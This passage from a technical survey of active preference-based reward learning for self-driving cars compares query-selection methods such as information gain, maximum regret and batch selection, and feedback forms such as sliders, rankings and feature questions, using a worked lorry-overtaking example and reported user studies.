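The left side is the factor by which the answer changes the belief in the weights w. The right side is the factor by which knowing w would change the probability of the answer. If we take the logarithm of both sides and average over all weights and answers, the left side becomes the reduction in uncertainty about the weights. The right side becomes the reduction in uncertainty about the answer that would come from knowing the weights. So

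information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would still be if the learner knew the person's weights. The best questions are therefore ones that the person can answer easily but whose answers the learner can't predict.

In the example, the learner's uncertainty about the answer is H(0.457), or 0.99 bits. A hurried person's answer has an uncertainty of 0.72 bits, a balanced person's 0.99 and a cautious person's 0.56. These average 0.75 bits. The information gain is the difference between 0.99 and 0.75, or 0.24 bits. The table compares this query with the two bad ones.

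| Query | Average volume removed | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake or follow | 0.496 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Two identical clips | 0.500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clean overtake or dawdling | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Less than 0.001 |

Volume removal correctly rejects the third query because the learner can already predict the answer. But it wrongly treats all unpredictable answers as informative, even when the person is just guessing. If people never guessed or made mistakes, the second term would be zero and the two measures would rank queries in the same order.

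Information gain takes about as much computing as volume removal, since both need only the probability of each answer under each sampled set of weights. But it depends more on the choice model, because its estimate of the person's uncertainty comes entirely from that model. If the learner in the example assumed a β of 20 when the true value was 5, it would calculate an expected gain of 0.69 bits from the overtake-or-follow question instead of 0.24. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the choice model limits their method.

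### Does it work better with people?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two measures in simulations of Driver and three other tasks, with 100 randomly chosen reward functions. Information gain led to significantly faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes on questions chosen by information gain than on those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than on random questions. Their mistakes followed the same logistic model that the learner used to choose its questions, and this match favours information gain.

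The user study is better evidence. Fifteen people answered questions about Driver and about a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve did so for a real robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the two clips apart, and this difference was significant for Driver (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005).

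At the end, participants compared two trajectories, each optimised for the weights learned from one of the two sets of questions. In both Driver and the tossing task, they significantly preferred the trajectory learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). This is the most important result, because easy questions are of little use if the car doesn't drive better afterwards. However, participants had ranked the features by importance before they started, to encourage consistent answers. Passengers who had not done so might give noisier answers.

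### When to stop asking

The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, measured in bits, for something such as the time it takes to answer. The learner subtracts the penalty from each question's information gain and asks the question with the highest result. It stops when the highest result is negative.

Suppose that overtake-or-follow is the only question available, and that the learner asks it only when the expected information gain exceeds 0.2 bits. The expected gain is 0.24 bits at first, so the learner asks. It then falls to 0.18 bits if the person says "follow" and 0.17 if they say "overtake", so the learner stops in either case.

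Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that this rule is optimal, again based on diminishing returns. But the proof compares stopping with asking a list of further questions fixed in advance, whereas a real learner can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. A surprising answer can make the learner less certain, so that later questions become worth more than any question is now. The proof does not rule out such cases, which a learner that stopped early would miss, though they may be rare in practice.

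Someone also has to decide how many bits of information a question must be expected to yield to be worth asking. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set this threshold based on when learning levelled off for 100 simulated people, then tested the stopping rule on 100 others. It stopped at close to the best moment in all four tasks. A carmaker could set the threshold in a similar way, but would need data on when real passengers get tired of answering.

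### Asking in batches

Good questions take time to compute. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) found that generating each Driver query by volume removal took an average of 79 seconds, while the person waited. Each query depends on the previous answer, so the program can't prepare queries in advance or send several to different people at once.

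Bıyık and Sadigh's solution is to choose ten questions at a time and update the program's belief only after it has all ten answers. This cut the average computing time to about 5.5 seconds per question. For 70 questions, the total would fall from about an hour and a half to less than seven minutes. The researchers acknowledge that part of the saving comes from choosing questions from a fixed collection instead of building them.

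The drawback is that later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to earlier ones. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries makes this worse, because they tend to be nearly identical. If the best query is about overtaking a lorry with a certain gap, the next nine may be about overtaking it with almost the same gap, and one answer largely settles them all. A good batch therefore needs questions that are varied as well as informative. Checking every possible batch is impractical, since even a shortlist of 200 queries gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten.

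Bıyık and Sadigh tried several shortcuts, and the most successful was *successive elimination*. The program starts with the 200 highest-scoring queries and finds the two that are most alike, judged by the differences in features between their clips. It discards the lower-scoring one and repeats this until ten remain. The highest-scoring query always survives, which gives the method a convergence bound like Sadigh's. However, the bound allows ten times as many questions for batches of ten, because the proof covers the worst case, in which the other nine give the learner no information.

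Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, replaced volume removal with information gain and added a more principled way to balance information and variety, called a determinantal point process. It gives every possible batch a score. For a batch of two queries, in the simplest case, the score is

q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ are the information gains of the two queries and s is their similarity, from near 0 for very different queries to 1 for identical ones. Two equally informative queries with a similarity of 0.1 score about five times as high as two with a similarity of 0.9. The program builds the batch one query at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most.

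In simulations with 100 random reward functions, this method learned significantly faster than every other batch method on Driver and three of the other four tasks. Successive elimination was best on the fifth, a lunar lander task. The simulated people never made mistakes. Choosing a Driver query took about 3 seconds, compared with 36 seconds when the program built queries one at a time.

The evidence from people is older and comes from successive elimination with volume removal. Ten people each answered 150 Driver questions in Bıyık and Sadigh's study, which Biyik and colleagues report again in 2024. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in the test scenario, but the researchers judged this by eye instead of measuring the driving or asking the participants. The car's speed was also fixed, so the program only had to choose the steering.

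Eight of the ten participants had similar, conventional preferences, which is unsurprising because the researchers had told everyone to aim for safe and efficient driving. Of the other two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second mistook some collisions for near misses and considered them acceptable for the sake of speed. The learner was also less certain about these two participants' weights. Choosing better questions can't fix answers like these, because it only helps the learner conclude sooner that the person accepts collisions.

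### Choosing questions for neural networks

All these methods need a sample of plausible weights, but drawing one usually takes too much computation when the reward function is a neural network. A common workaround is to train several networks separately, often five, and treat this ensemble as the sample. Every network then needs more training after each answer.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, published in September 2026, make the sampling cheaper by restricting how the network can change. First they train it briefly on a small set of answers and record how its parameters move. From these movements they extract 200 main directions. The learner then keeps a belief over only 200 numbers z, which determine all the network's parameters θ through

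θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is the network after the initial training and the matrix A holds the 200 directions. The belief is a bell curve, and the learner updates it with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate one measurement at a time. Each update needs only the latest answer. The learner can then quickly draw 100 networks and use them to calculate the information gain of every available query.

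Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running robots, mazes and a robotic hand, with 60 questions per task. Averaged over the tasks, their method predicted unseen answers at least as well as four established alternatives. It ran about five times as fast as an ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest alternative. It still gave the best predictions when every method used only five sampled networks, so its advantage did not come only from using more networks.

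They also compared three ways to choose questions: disagreement, entropy and information gain. Disagreement selects the question on which the sampled networks' predicted answers vary most. Entropy usually selects the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Choosing questions by information gain did at least as well as asking random ones for all five methods. With each of the other two, at least one method would have done better with random questions.

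Entropy and disagreement can share volume removal's flaw of favoring clips that are identical or nearly so. Entropy, in its usual form, is only the first term of information gain, so for questions with two answers it ranks queries exactly as volume removal does and gives two identical clips the top score. Disagreement avoids identical clips if it compares the networks' probabilities. But if it counts only which clip each network prefers, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so two nearly identical clips can split the networks evenly and score highly.

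It is uncertain how well these results carry over to driving, because none of the tasks involved driving and a program gave most of the answers. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted those answers well, which they attribute to differences between the people. A single bell curve can represent uncertainty about one person but not a population in which some want to overtake and others want to follow. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the approach would work for foundation models, which are very large networks.

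Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour either. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods produced policies of similar quality, about as good as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Some of what a learner finds out about a reward function evidently does not affect the policy's behaviour, which is a reason to choose questions by how much regret their answers would prevent.

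## Choosing questions by their effect on the driving

After the first answer of "follow" in the lorry example, most of the learner's remaining uncertainty is about whether the person is balanced or cautious. Settling this would not change how the car drives in that scene, because following scores higher than overtaking under both sets of weights (0.60 to 0.55 and 0.72 to 0.34). A question that helps settle it still has positive expected information gain. If the learner had ruled out the hurried weights and thought the other two equally likely, asking "overtake or follow?" would have an expected gain of 0.09 bits, although the car would follow whatever the answer.

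The distinction can matter in another scene. If the car approaching in the faster lane were further back, so that overtaking had a clearance of 0.4 instead of 0.2, a balanced person would prefer to overtake (0.65 to 0.60), while a cautious one would still prefer to follow (0.72 to 0.50). A question's value therefore depends on the scenes the car will later encounter.

### Weight error and path error

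Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, distinguish two ways for a learner to be wrong. *Weight error* compares the learned weights with the person's true ones:

weight error = ½ (1 − cosine of the angle between them)

It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. *Path error* compares the driving. The program finds the best path for the learned weights and scores it with the true weights. For a reward function, the error is the share of the best possible score that the person loses:

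path error = 1 − R(learned path) / R(best path)

In the lorry example, the weight error is 0.07 whether the learner mistakes a balanced person for a cautious one or a hurried one. It still makes the right choice if it thinks the person is cautious, but if it thinks they are hurried, it overtakes and loses 8% of the score.

| Person's true weights | Loss if the car overtakes | Loss if the car follows |
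|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0 | 37% |
| Balanced | 8% | 0 |
| Cautious | 53% | 0 |

To see how far the two errors differ in a less artificial case, Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for the Driver task and computed both errors for each. The weight errors covered their range evenly. The path errors bunched around a few values, even though the car's controls vary continuously, so many different weights must lead to nearly the same driving. The planning method may have increased the bunching. In their main experiments, Wilde and colleagues replaced the planning software's path with one from a precomputed set whenever the precomputed path scored better. If they did the same here, that alone would cause some bunching.

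### Asking about the costliest mistake

Their method, *maximum regret*, looks for two plausible sets of weights that would be costly to confuse. In the driving tasks it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 sets of weights at random and compute the best path for each.
2. For every pair of sets, compute the regret in both directions: what a person with the first weights would lose if the car drove the second set's best path, and the reverse. Add the two.
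3. Multiply this sum by the learner's current belief in each of the two sets.
4. Show the person the two best paths from the pair with the highest product.
5. Update the belief and go back to step 3.

After the last question, the car drives the best path for the average weights. In the lorry example, with all three candidates equally likely, confusing hurried with cautious gives a summed regret of 0.90 and a product of 0.10. The product is 0.05 for hurried and balanced, and zero for balanced and cautious. The learner therefore shows the best path for a hurried person, which is overtaking, and the best path for a cautious person, which is following. Once the hurried weights are ruled out, every product is zero and there is no reason to ask more about this scene.

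Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain on simulated people, using ten questions per run and 200 runs per task. On the standard Driver task, information gain came closer to the true weights. Maximum regret led to better driving between the second and eighth questions, and information gain led to slightly better driving after the ninth and tenth. They consider the two methods equally good overall.

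The gap was wider on a version with more features, such as distance travelled, sideways acceleration and the smallest distance to the other car. Neither method learned these weights well, but maximum regret had brought the average path error close to zero by the eighth question. Information gain hardly improved after the sixth question and still had a median path error of about 0.05 after the tenth. In a third task, with a mobile robot and 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five questions.

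In the driving tasks, maximum regret chose its questions from 40,000 pairs of best paths, while information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths. Wilde and colleagues report that using the best paths for information gain as well made no difference to the result. The maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer. In Driver, the simulated people had an average probability of 94% of choosing the better path, compared with 84% for information gain. This is a by-product of the method, since two paths with a large regret between them must differ a lot in score.

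Using a ratio is a weakness, because adding a constant to every score changes the ratio but not the person's answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, which Wilde co-wrote a year later, chooses questions by the difference in score instead.

### Does a good path in one scene mean good paths in others?

Wilde and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated people and 200 estimates of each person's weights. They compared path error and weight error in the original Driver scene with path error in five new scenes, in which the other car started from a different state. Path error in the original scene predicted path error in the new ones well, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation for weight error was only 0.28. With the extra features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

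This is good evidence that weight error is a poor predictor of driving unless it is tiny (below 0.01, the car drove the best path in every scene). It is weaker evidence that learning about one scene is enough, because the new scenes differed from the old one only in where and how the other car started. In the mobile robot task, where a new scene meant a new start and destination, neither error predicted anything. The lorry example has the same problem on a small scale. A learner that mistakes a balanced person for a cautious one has no path error in the first scene, but loses 8% of the score when the approaching car is further back.

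### Asking only when the answer could change the next action

A car could also put its questions during the drive. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), the program asks a person to choose between two possible next actions, but only if the answer is likely to be useful immediately. It computes

value of asking = expected score of the best action after the answer − expected score of the best action now

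and asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold.

At the start of the lorry example, the learner would choose to follow. An answer of "follow" would not change that choice, but an answer of "overtake", which has a probability of 0.46, would make the learner switch, with an expected gain of 0.11. The value of the question is therefore 0.46 × 0.11, or about 0.05. If the person answers "follow", asking the same question again has an information gain of 0.18 bits but a value of zero, because following would still be slightly better even if the second answer were "overtake".

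Two such answers in a row would change the outcome, but a program that plans only one question ahead can't account for that. Myers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that an opposite error may partly offset it. The program estimates an action's score as if the person's preferences will be known from then on.

They tested the method on a simulated crowded highway, where the car could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The simulated passengers differed in their preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. The program asked fewer questions than one that asked at random and one that asked when uncertain, and its driving scored significantly higher than theirs. Human participants online also preferred its questions and driving. In a real car, though, the passenger would have to notice, understand and answer a question about a lane change before the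 gap closed.

### Learning a reward only up to equivalent behaviour

Maximum regret needs a planner that can find the best path for any set of weights, and such a planner is not always available. It is also based only on best paths, but engineers may want a reward function for other uses, such as ranking manoeuvres that another program proposes. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the engineer decide when two reward functions count as equivalent.

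The engineer supplies a similarity measure f(w, w′), which is high when two sets of weights agree in the way that matters for the task. Ideally, the learner would make its weights similar to the person's true weights, but it doesn't know those. It uses its belief as a stand-in and asks the question after which two sets of weights, drawn at random from the updated belief, should be most similar on average. This means choosing the question that maximises the following sum over its possible answers a:

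Σ E[P(a | w) P(a | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(a | w)]

Both averages are over the current belief, so the program has to sample that belief only once for each question it asks, however many candidate questions it considers.

For example, let f be minus the summed regret between two sets of weights. At the start of the lorry example, two randomly drawn sets have an average summed regret of 0.30. Asking "overtake or follow?" is expected to reduce this to 0.21. When only the balanced and cautious weights remain, the average is zero, and no question about this scene can improve it. Ellis and colleagues show that the same formula gives information gain with a different f.

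Researchers have tried three other measures of how similar two reward functions are. The first checks whether they predict the same answers to a set of test questions. The second, EPIC, is a distance that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. The third compares how strongly the two reward functions favour each trajectory in a set. The test questions or trajectories can come from the setting where the reward function will be used, even if the person answers questions about a different setting.

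The experiments focused on this kind of transfer, but none involved driving. One used 15 invented features whose typical values changed between settings. In another, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the reward then had to work for a different arm. The third used a veterinary forum to learn what makes a good comment, then applied the result to a philosophy forum. A program answered the questions in all three. The new criterion beat information gain in each, by up to 85%. On the forum comments, though, choosing questions by the first measure gave better scores on the third measure than choosing them by the third measure itself. Learning a reward from questions asked in a motorway simulator and then using it to drive in a city poses a similar problem, so testing the criterion on driving would be worthwhile.

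### What a scene allows a question to reveal

The learner can show only trajectories that are possible in the scene, whatever rule it uses to choose questions. On an empty road, for example, no pair of paths would reveal how much clearance a person wants. Sadigh and colleagues' original method chose the starting situation and the other car's movements, but many later methods take their questions from a single fixed scene.

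*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, a method that searches for revealing scenes as well as revealing trajectories. For a given scene, the program draws possible weights from its belief and keeps a few that differ strongly from each other. It computes the best trajectory for each and finds the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. Then it changes the scene and repeats the search. Because each scene takes a lot of computing, the program builds a statistical model of how information gain varies between scenes, and uses it to pick a next scene where the predicted gain is high or uncertain. In the lorry example, it might move the approaching car back until balanced and cautious people wanted different manoeuvres.

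In the 2025 study, ten simulated people answered questions about routes over different kinds of ground on one map, and the researchers used the learned rewards to plan routes on three other maps. CRED's routes fell short of the best possible reward by 0.70% on average, compared with 4.43% for information gain applied to randomly generated trajectories in a fixed scene. In a second test, with delivery routes on real street maps, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33% respectively. CRED needed about 15 questions to converge, and the next best method needed about 25.

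Both parts of the method seem to be necessary, since dropping either one left it no better than the simpler method. Computing best trajectories without changing the scene left a shortfall of 4.54% on the new maps, and changing the scene without considering several possible sets of weights left 4.77%.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to a lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and a delivery robot. It measured how closely the learned scores matched the true ones, instead of measuring the behaviour. The correlations reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906. Searching for good scenes mostly worked better than trying the same number of random ones. The exception was a method for the delivery robot that could show routes that never reached the destination. Showing these routes helped in simulation, but people found them harder to judge.

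In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each method. CRED's median correlation with the true reward was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for delivery, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random trajectories in random scenes. The researchers had told everyone what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. The study therefore shows that CRED can recover assigned preferences from real people's answers, but not that people liked the result.

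None of these tasks has other road users. A program that designs traffic scenes would also have to simulate other drivers' reactions realistically, or people would be judging manoeuvres that could not happen. Developers with recordings from many cars can look for revealing scenes instead of inventing them. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that most driving is too ordinary to show a style. Its method uses records of human drivers taking over from the automated system to find the kinds of scene worth labelling, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. The takeovers are sorted into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative".

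### How much the choice of question changes the driving

Many of the early comparisons, including the simulations by Sadigh and by Bıyık and colleagues, measured only the angle between the learned and the true weights, so they can't show how well the car would drive. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* is more useful because it reports both the accuracy of the weights and the quality of the driving for the same runs. Its experiments used a version of Driver with ten features and simulated people who could also answer "about equal". In the table, 1 is perfect in every row, and "driving" is the share of the best possible reward that the car collects.

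| Measure and method | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, information gain | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Weights, maximum regret | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Weights, random questions | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Driving, information gain | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Driving, maximum regret | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Driving, random questions | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The car drives well long before the learned weights are accurate. Information gain and maximum regret differ greatly in the accuracy of their weights but only slightly in driving, and which one drives better changes between 5 and 20 questions. Random questions do worse than both throughout. When the simulated people gave more detailed answers on a slider, all three methods reached at least 0.99 after 20 questions, so the choice of questions affected only how quickly they got there.

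Because maximum regret focuses on the best driving, it learned little in the slider runs about driving that was clearly not the best. It was therefore worse than random questions at predicting people's answers about random pairs of trajectories. This would matter if engineers used the reward function to compare mediocre options, for instance when every safe manoeuvre is unpleasant.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* combines the two ideas. Its method first finds the two plausible policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that gives the most information about that difference. In one illustration, a robot collecting food for a person has two plausible plans. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. On Driver, this method led to slightly better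 driving than information gain, although it did not learn the weights more accurately.

The difference was much larger for a simulated swimming robot that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings of short clips, the regret was 2.4 for the new method, 13.3 for information gain and 11.8 for random questions. Most of the corridor was irrelevant to the robot's next improvement, but the other methods asked about all of it. The new method took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the others. The researchers also warn that a method designed for one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward function for others.

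*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares choosing questions by regret with choosing them by information about the reward, for a learner that asks for demonstrations in a grid world. Choosing by regret was much better when the learner could start from only two places, but the two methods did about equally well when it could start from anywhere. A learner that must act well everywhere needs to know nearly the whole reward function, so it can leave little of it unlearned. If this carries over to cars, choosing by regret should help most with a narrow task, such as merging at one junction, and least with general driving, though none of these studies has tested that on a road.

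There is little direct evidence on driving from 2025 and 2026. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) tracks regret over 50 comparisons by a simulated passenger. Its method starts from a model of how people drive, which shortened the learning and mostly kept the program from trying extreme styles. That is an advantage if the passenger has to sit through each style, but there were only five runs per method. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) also evaluates the resulting behaviour, though for controllers in general. A controller that learned from 20 well-chosen pairs performed about as well as one that learned from 280. *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) still selects questions by information gain, but directs them at the features the learner has the least information about.

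Even fewer studies ask people to judge the final behaviour. Apart from the user studies by Bıyık and colleagues and by Myers and colleagues, one example is *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, which tested a robot that serves drinks. The 18 participants rated the behaviour learned from ten information-gain questions at 4.2 out of 5 and that learned from ten random questions at 3.6, a difference of borderline statistical significance. None of these studies had people compare driving learned by maximum regret with driving learned by information gain.

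## Kinds of question a car can ask

Most of the experiments asked people only which of two clips is better. That answer provides at most one bit of information, however well the program chooses the clips. A question with n possible answers can provide up to log₂ n bits, so researchers have tried questions with more possible answers, such as rankings, sliders and spoken comments. Others ask for a safety label separate from the preference, or link several comparisons to follow a passenger's changing mood, as Basu does. These questions take more effort to answer, and each kind needs its own choice model, which can introduce its own errors.

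### Letting people say "about equal"

The smallest change is to add a third button. Someone who likes two clips equally has to guess if there are only two buttons, and the learner treats the guess as evidence. Bıyık and colleagues model the third answer with a threshold δ. The larger it is, the bigger the gap in score has to be before people notice it:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β[R(A) − R(B)]))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

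P(B) is the first formula with A and B swapped. If δ is zero, nobody ever says "about equal" and the ordinary model returns.

With δ at 1, the value in their experiments, and β at 5, the hurried, balanced and cautious people in the lorry example would answer "about equal" with probabilities of 0.32, 0.46 and 0.24. That answer raises the learner's belief in the balanced weights from 0.33 to 0.45. With only two buttons, a balanced person would have had to choose one of the two options, which would have shifted the learner's belief towards the hurried or cautious weights. Adding the "about equal" option raises the question's expected information gain from 0.24 to 0.29 bits.

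In simulations of Driver and three other tasks, the third button consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It helped volume removal a lot, because two identical clips no longer count as a perfect question. Information gain still led to faster learning. Oddly, with δ at 1, the formula predicts that someone who watches the same clip twice will still prefer one of the showings 54% of the time.

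### Rankings

People can also rank three or more clips. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) treat a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. Under this model, which statisticians call the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

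Suppose the car behind the lorry could also wait for the approaching vehicle to pass and then overtake, with progress 0.6 and clearance 0.7. The probability that a cautious person ranks following first, waiting second and overtaking at once last is 0.51 × 0.85, or 0.43. For a hurried person, it is 0.14 × 0.33, or 0.05. A cautious person is therefore about nine times as likely as a hurried one to give this ranking, but only about four times as likely to answer "follow" to the original question.

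Palan and colleagues tested rankings on Driver and a lunar lander, asking simulated people 25 questions per run. Learning was significantly faster with rankings than with only the best clip named, and ranking three clips worked as well as picking the best of five. But the simulated people ranked clips exactly as the formula assumes. A real person might order the two worst clips carelessly, and the learner would weight that part of the ranking as heavily as the rest.

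### Sliders

A slider asks how much better one clip is than the other. The person watches both and moves a marker between them, leaving it in the middle if they have no preference. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* assumes that the position depends on the gap in score, as a fraction of the largest gap the person sees between any two trajectories in the scene:

slider position = [R(A) − R(B)] / (α × largest gap)

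The marker can move between −1 and 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily someone moves it all the way to either end. When α is 0.5, a gap half the size of the largest is enough for them to do so. The learner estimates α together with the weights. The model also adds bell-shaped noise to the marker's position.

In the lorry example, suppose the best available trajectory is the clean overtake from before and the worst is dawdling close behind the lorry. With α at 1 and no noise, a hurried person would move the marker 0.54 of the way towards overtaking. A balanced person would move it 0.09 of the way towards following, and a cautious person would move it 0.66 of the way towards following. The balanced and cautious people would both say "follow" if they had to choose, so only the slider distinguishes them.

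In simulations on the ten-feature version of Driver, the slider improved the accuracy of the weights after 20 questions by about 0.1, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It did so whether the program chose questions by information gain, by maximum regret or at random. The noise in these simulations had a standard deviation of 0.1. For real people, the researchers chose 0.35 after pilot trials, which would put the balanced and cautious positions less than two standard deviations apart. They say such a high value may mean the model is inaccurate.

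The user studies, with 18 and 14 people, used a robot that serves drinks, not a car. The rewards learned from sliders predicted people's later answers significantly better than those learned from choices with an "about equal" button. But people did not rate the robot's resulting behaviour significantly higher. They also found the slider harder to use (p < 0.01) and no more expressive.

### Asking which feature decided it

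Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for the choice? They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in score. If all weights are positive, the probability of naming feature f is

P(f) = exp(β_f × w_f × |difference in f|) / (the sum of the same expression over all features)

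where β_f measures how consistently people answer this kind of question.

The second question can be informative even when the first is not. Nearly everybody prefers the clean overtake to dawdling, so the choice between them gives the learner almost no information. The clips differ by 0.5 in progress and 0.6 in clearance. With β_f at 5, a hurried person would name progress with a probability of 0.80, a balanced person 0.44 and a cautious person 0.13. The second answer therefore has an expected information gain of 0.24 bits.

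For overtake-or-follow, by contrast, the second question is redundant. Following makes less progress, so someone who prefers it must do so for the clearance. Yet the model treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known. After "follow" and "clearance", the belief in the cautious weights would rise to 0.68, as if the person had answered "follow" twice. Basu and colleagues describe independence as a design choice, which lets someone name the right feature even after picking the wrong clip. The double counting is probably less severe with more features, since several can then favour the same clip.

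Their study used seven driving features: closeness to the lane centre, closeness to the road edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and not reversing. They picked 19 plausible reward functions, leaving out implausible ones such as those that encouraged crashing. They computed the best trajectory for each function in each of 40 environments, all of which had another car on a fixed path. Pairing these trajectories gave a pool of 7,000 queries. The program chose from the pool by volume removal, counting every combination of clip and feature as a separate answer.

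In the first simulations, people with 20 different true reward functions answered up to 40 queries without mistakes. Adding the feature question significantly improved all four measures of success:

- the belief in the true weights
- the belief in all weights close to the true ones
- the similarity between the most probable weights and the true ones (the smallest effect, p = 0.02)
- the regret in test environments

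The results were similar when the simulated people made mistakes. However, Basu and colleagues assumed in this experiment that people answer comparisons more consistently when they are also asked a feature question, as their pilot study had suggested. Some of the advantage therefore came from more consistent comparison answers rather than from the feature answers.

In a later user study, ten students with at least a year's driving experience each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with feature questions, and the program learned one reward function from each set. In ten test environments, the students saw the best trajectory for each reward function and chose between them. They chose the trajectory from the reward function learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on how well it matched what they wanted and what they expected, whether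 they would like to ride in the car, and how well it balanced safety and efficiency.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the form of a question affects how much people like the resulting driving. But 20 comparisons with feature questions require 40 answers, and the study did not test whether 40 plain comparisons would have done as well. The program also chose the plain comparisons by volume removal, which tends to pick hard ones, so choosing them by information gain might have narrowed the difference. The students did not seem to mind the extra work, and rated the usefulness of feature questions at 5.8 out of 7. Basu and colleagues point out that the method needs features that people can understand, and people often can't understand the features a neural network has learned.

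### Letting people skip the feature question

Because naming a feature is harder than choosing a clip, Basu and colleagues also tried letting people answer "I don't know" to the feature question. Their simulated person gives this answer when all seven features matter about equally, meaning that the model's probability for each is within 0.066 of one seventh. The learner then uses only the comparison.

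Letting the person skip questions helped. After 40 queries, the learner's belief in the true weights was 0.016, compared with 0.012 when the person had to answer every question. The belief in all weights close to the true ones rose from 0.6 to 0.8. A forced answer to a question the person would have skipped is nearly random, so the learner loses little without it.

Basu and colleagues then had the program use the skipping rule when choosing questions, so that it could avoid those the person would skip. To their surprise, this made learning much worse. The two beliefs fell to 0.003 and 0.23, and the program learned about as well as it did without any feature questions. They suspect that volume removal works badly with this model of skipping. The program also did not treat a skip as evidence, although under the rule a skip implies that the features matter about equally. These figures come from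 100 runs with a single true reward function, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other people.

### Reason tags

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser version of the feature question. A person compares two clips and ticks any reasons that apply, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The test used a simulated off-road robot steering around obstacles, not road driving.

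A neural network learns to predict both the choices and the tags. The tags do not enter the choice model. They only encourage the network to represent the things people mention, in the hope that this also improves its reward. The researchers trained the network on 350 comparisons, with and without tags, and with and without a penalty on rewards that are large or change abruptly. They then trained policies on a mixture of the learned reward and an ordinary task reward. Three people judged the resulting paths without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results with the learned reward at the higher of two strengths:

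| Reward model learned from | Robot reached the goal | Judges preferred its path |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and tags | 68% | 67% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and tags, with the penalty | 73% | 80% |

The case for tags is weak so far. The judges liked the paths much more when the training included tags, but the penalty alone did better on both measures and takes no effort from the people answering. At the lower strength, adding tags to the penalty raised the success rate slightly, from 75% to 78%, and made almost no difference to the judges' opinions.

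### Free language

A passenger might find it more natural to say "leave more room" than to compare clips. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, show a person one clip and ask how to improve it. Beforehand, their system learns from pairs of clips, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. It learns to represent clips as points and comments as arrows in the same mathematical space, so that adding a comment's arrow to a clip's point gives the point for an imaginary improved clip.

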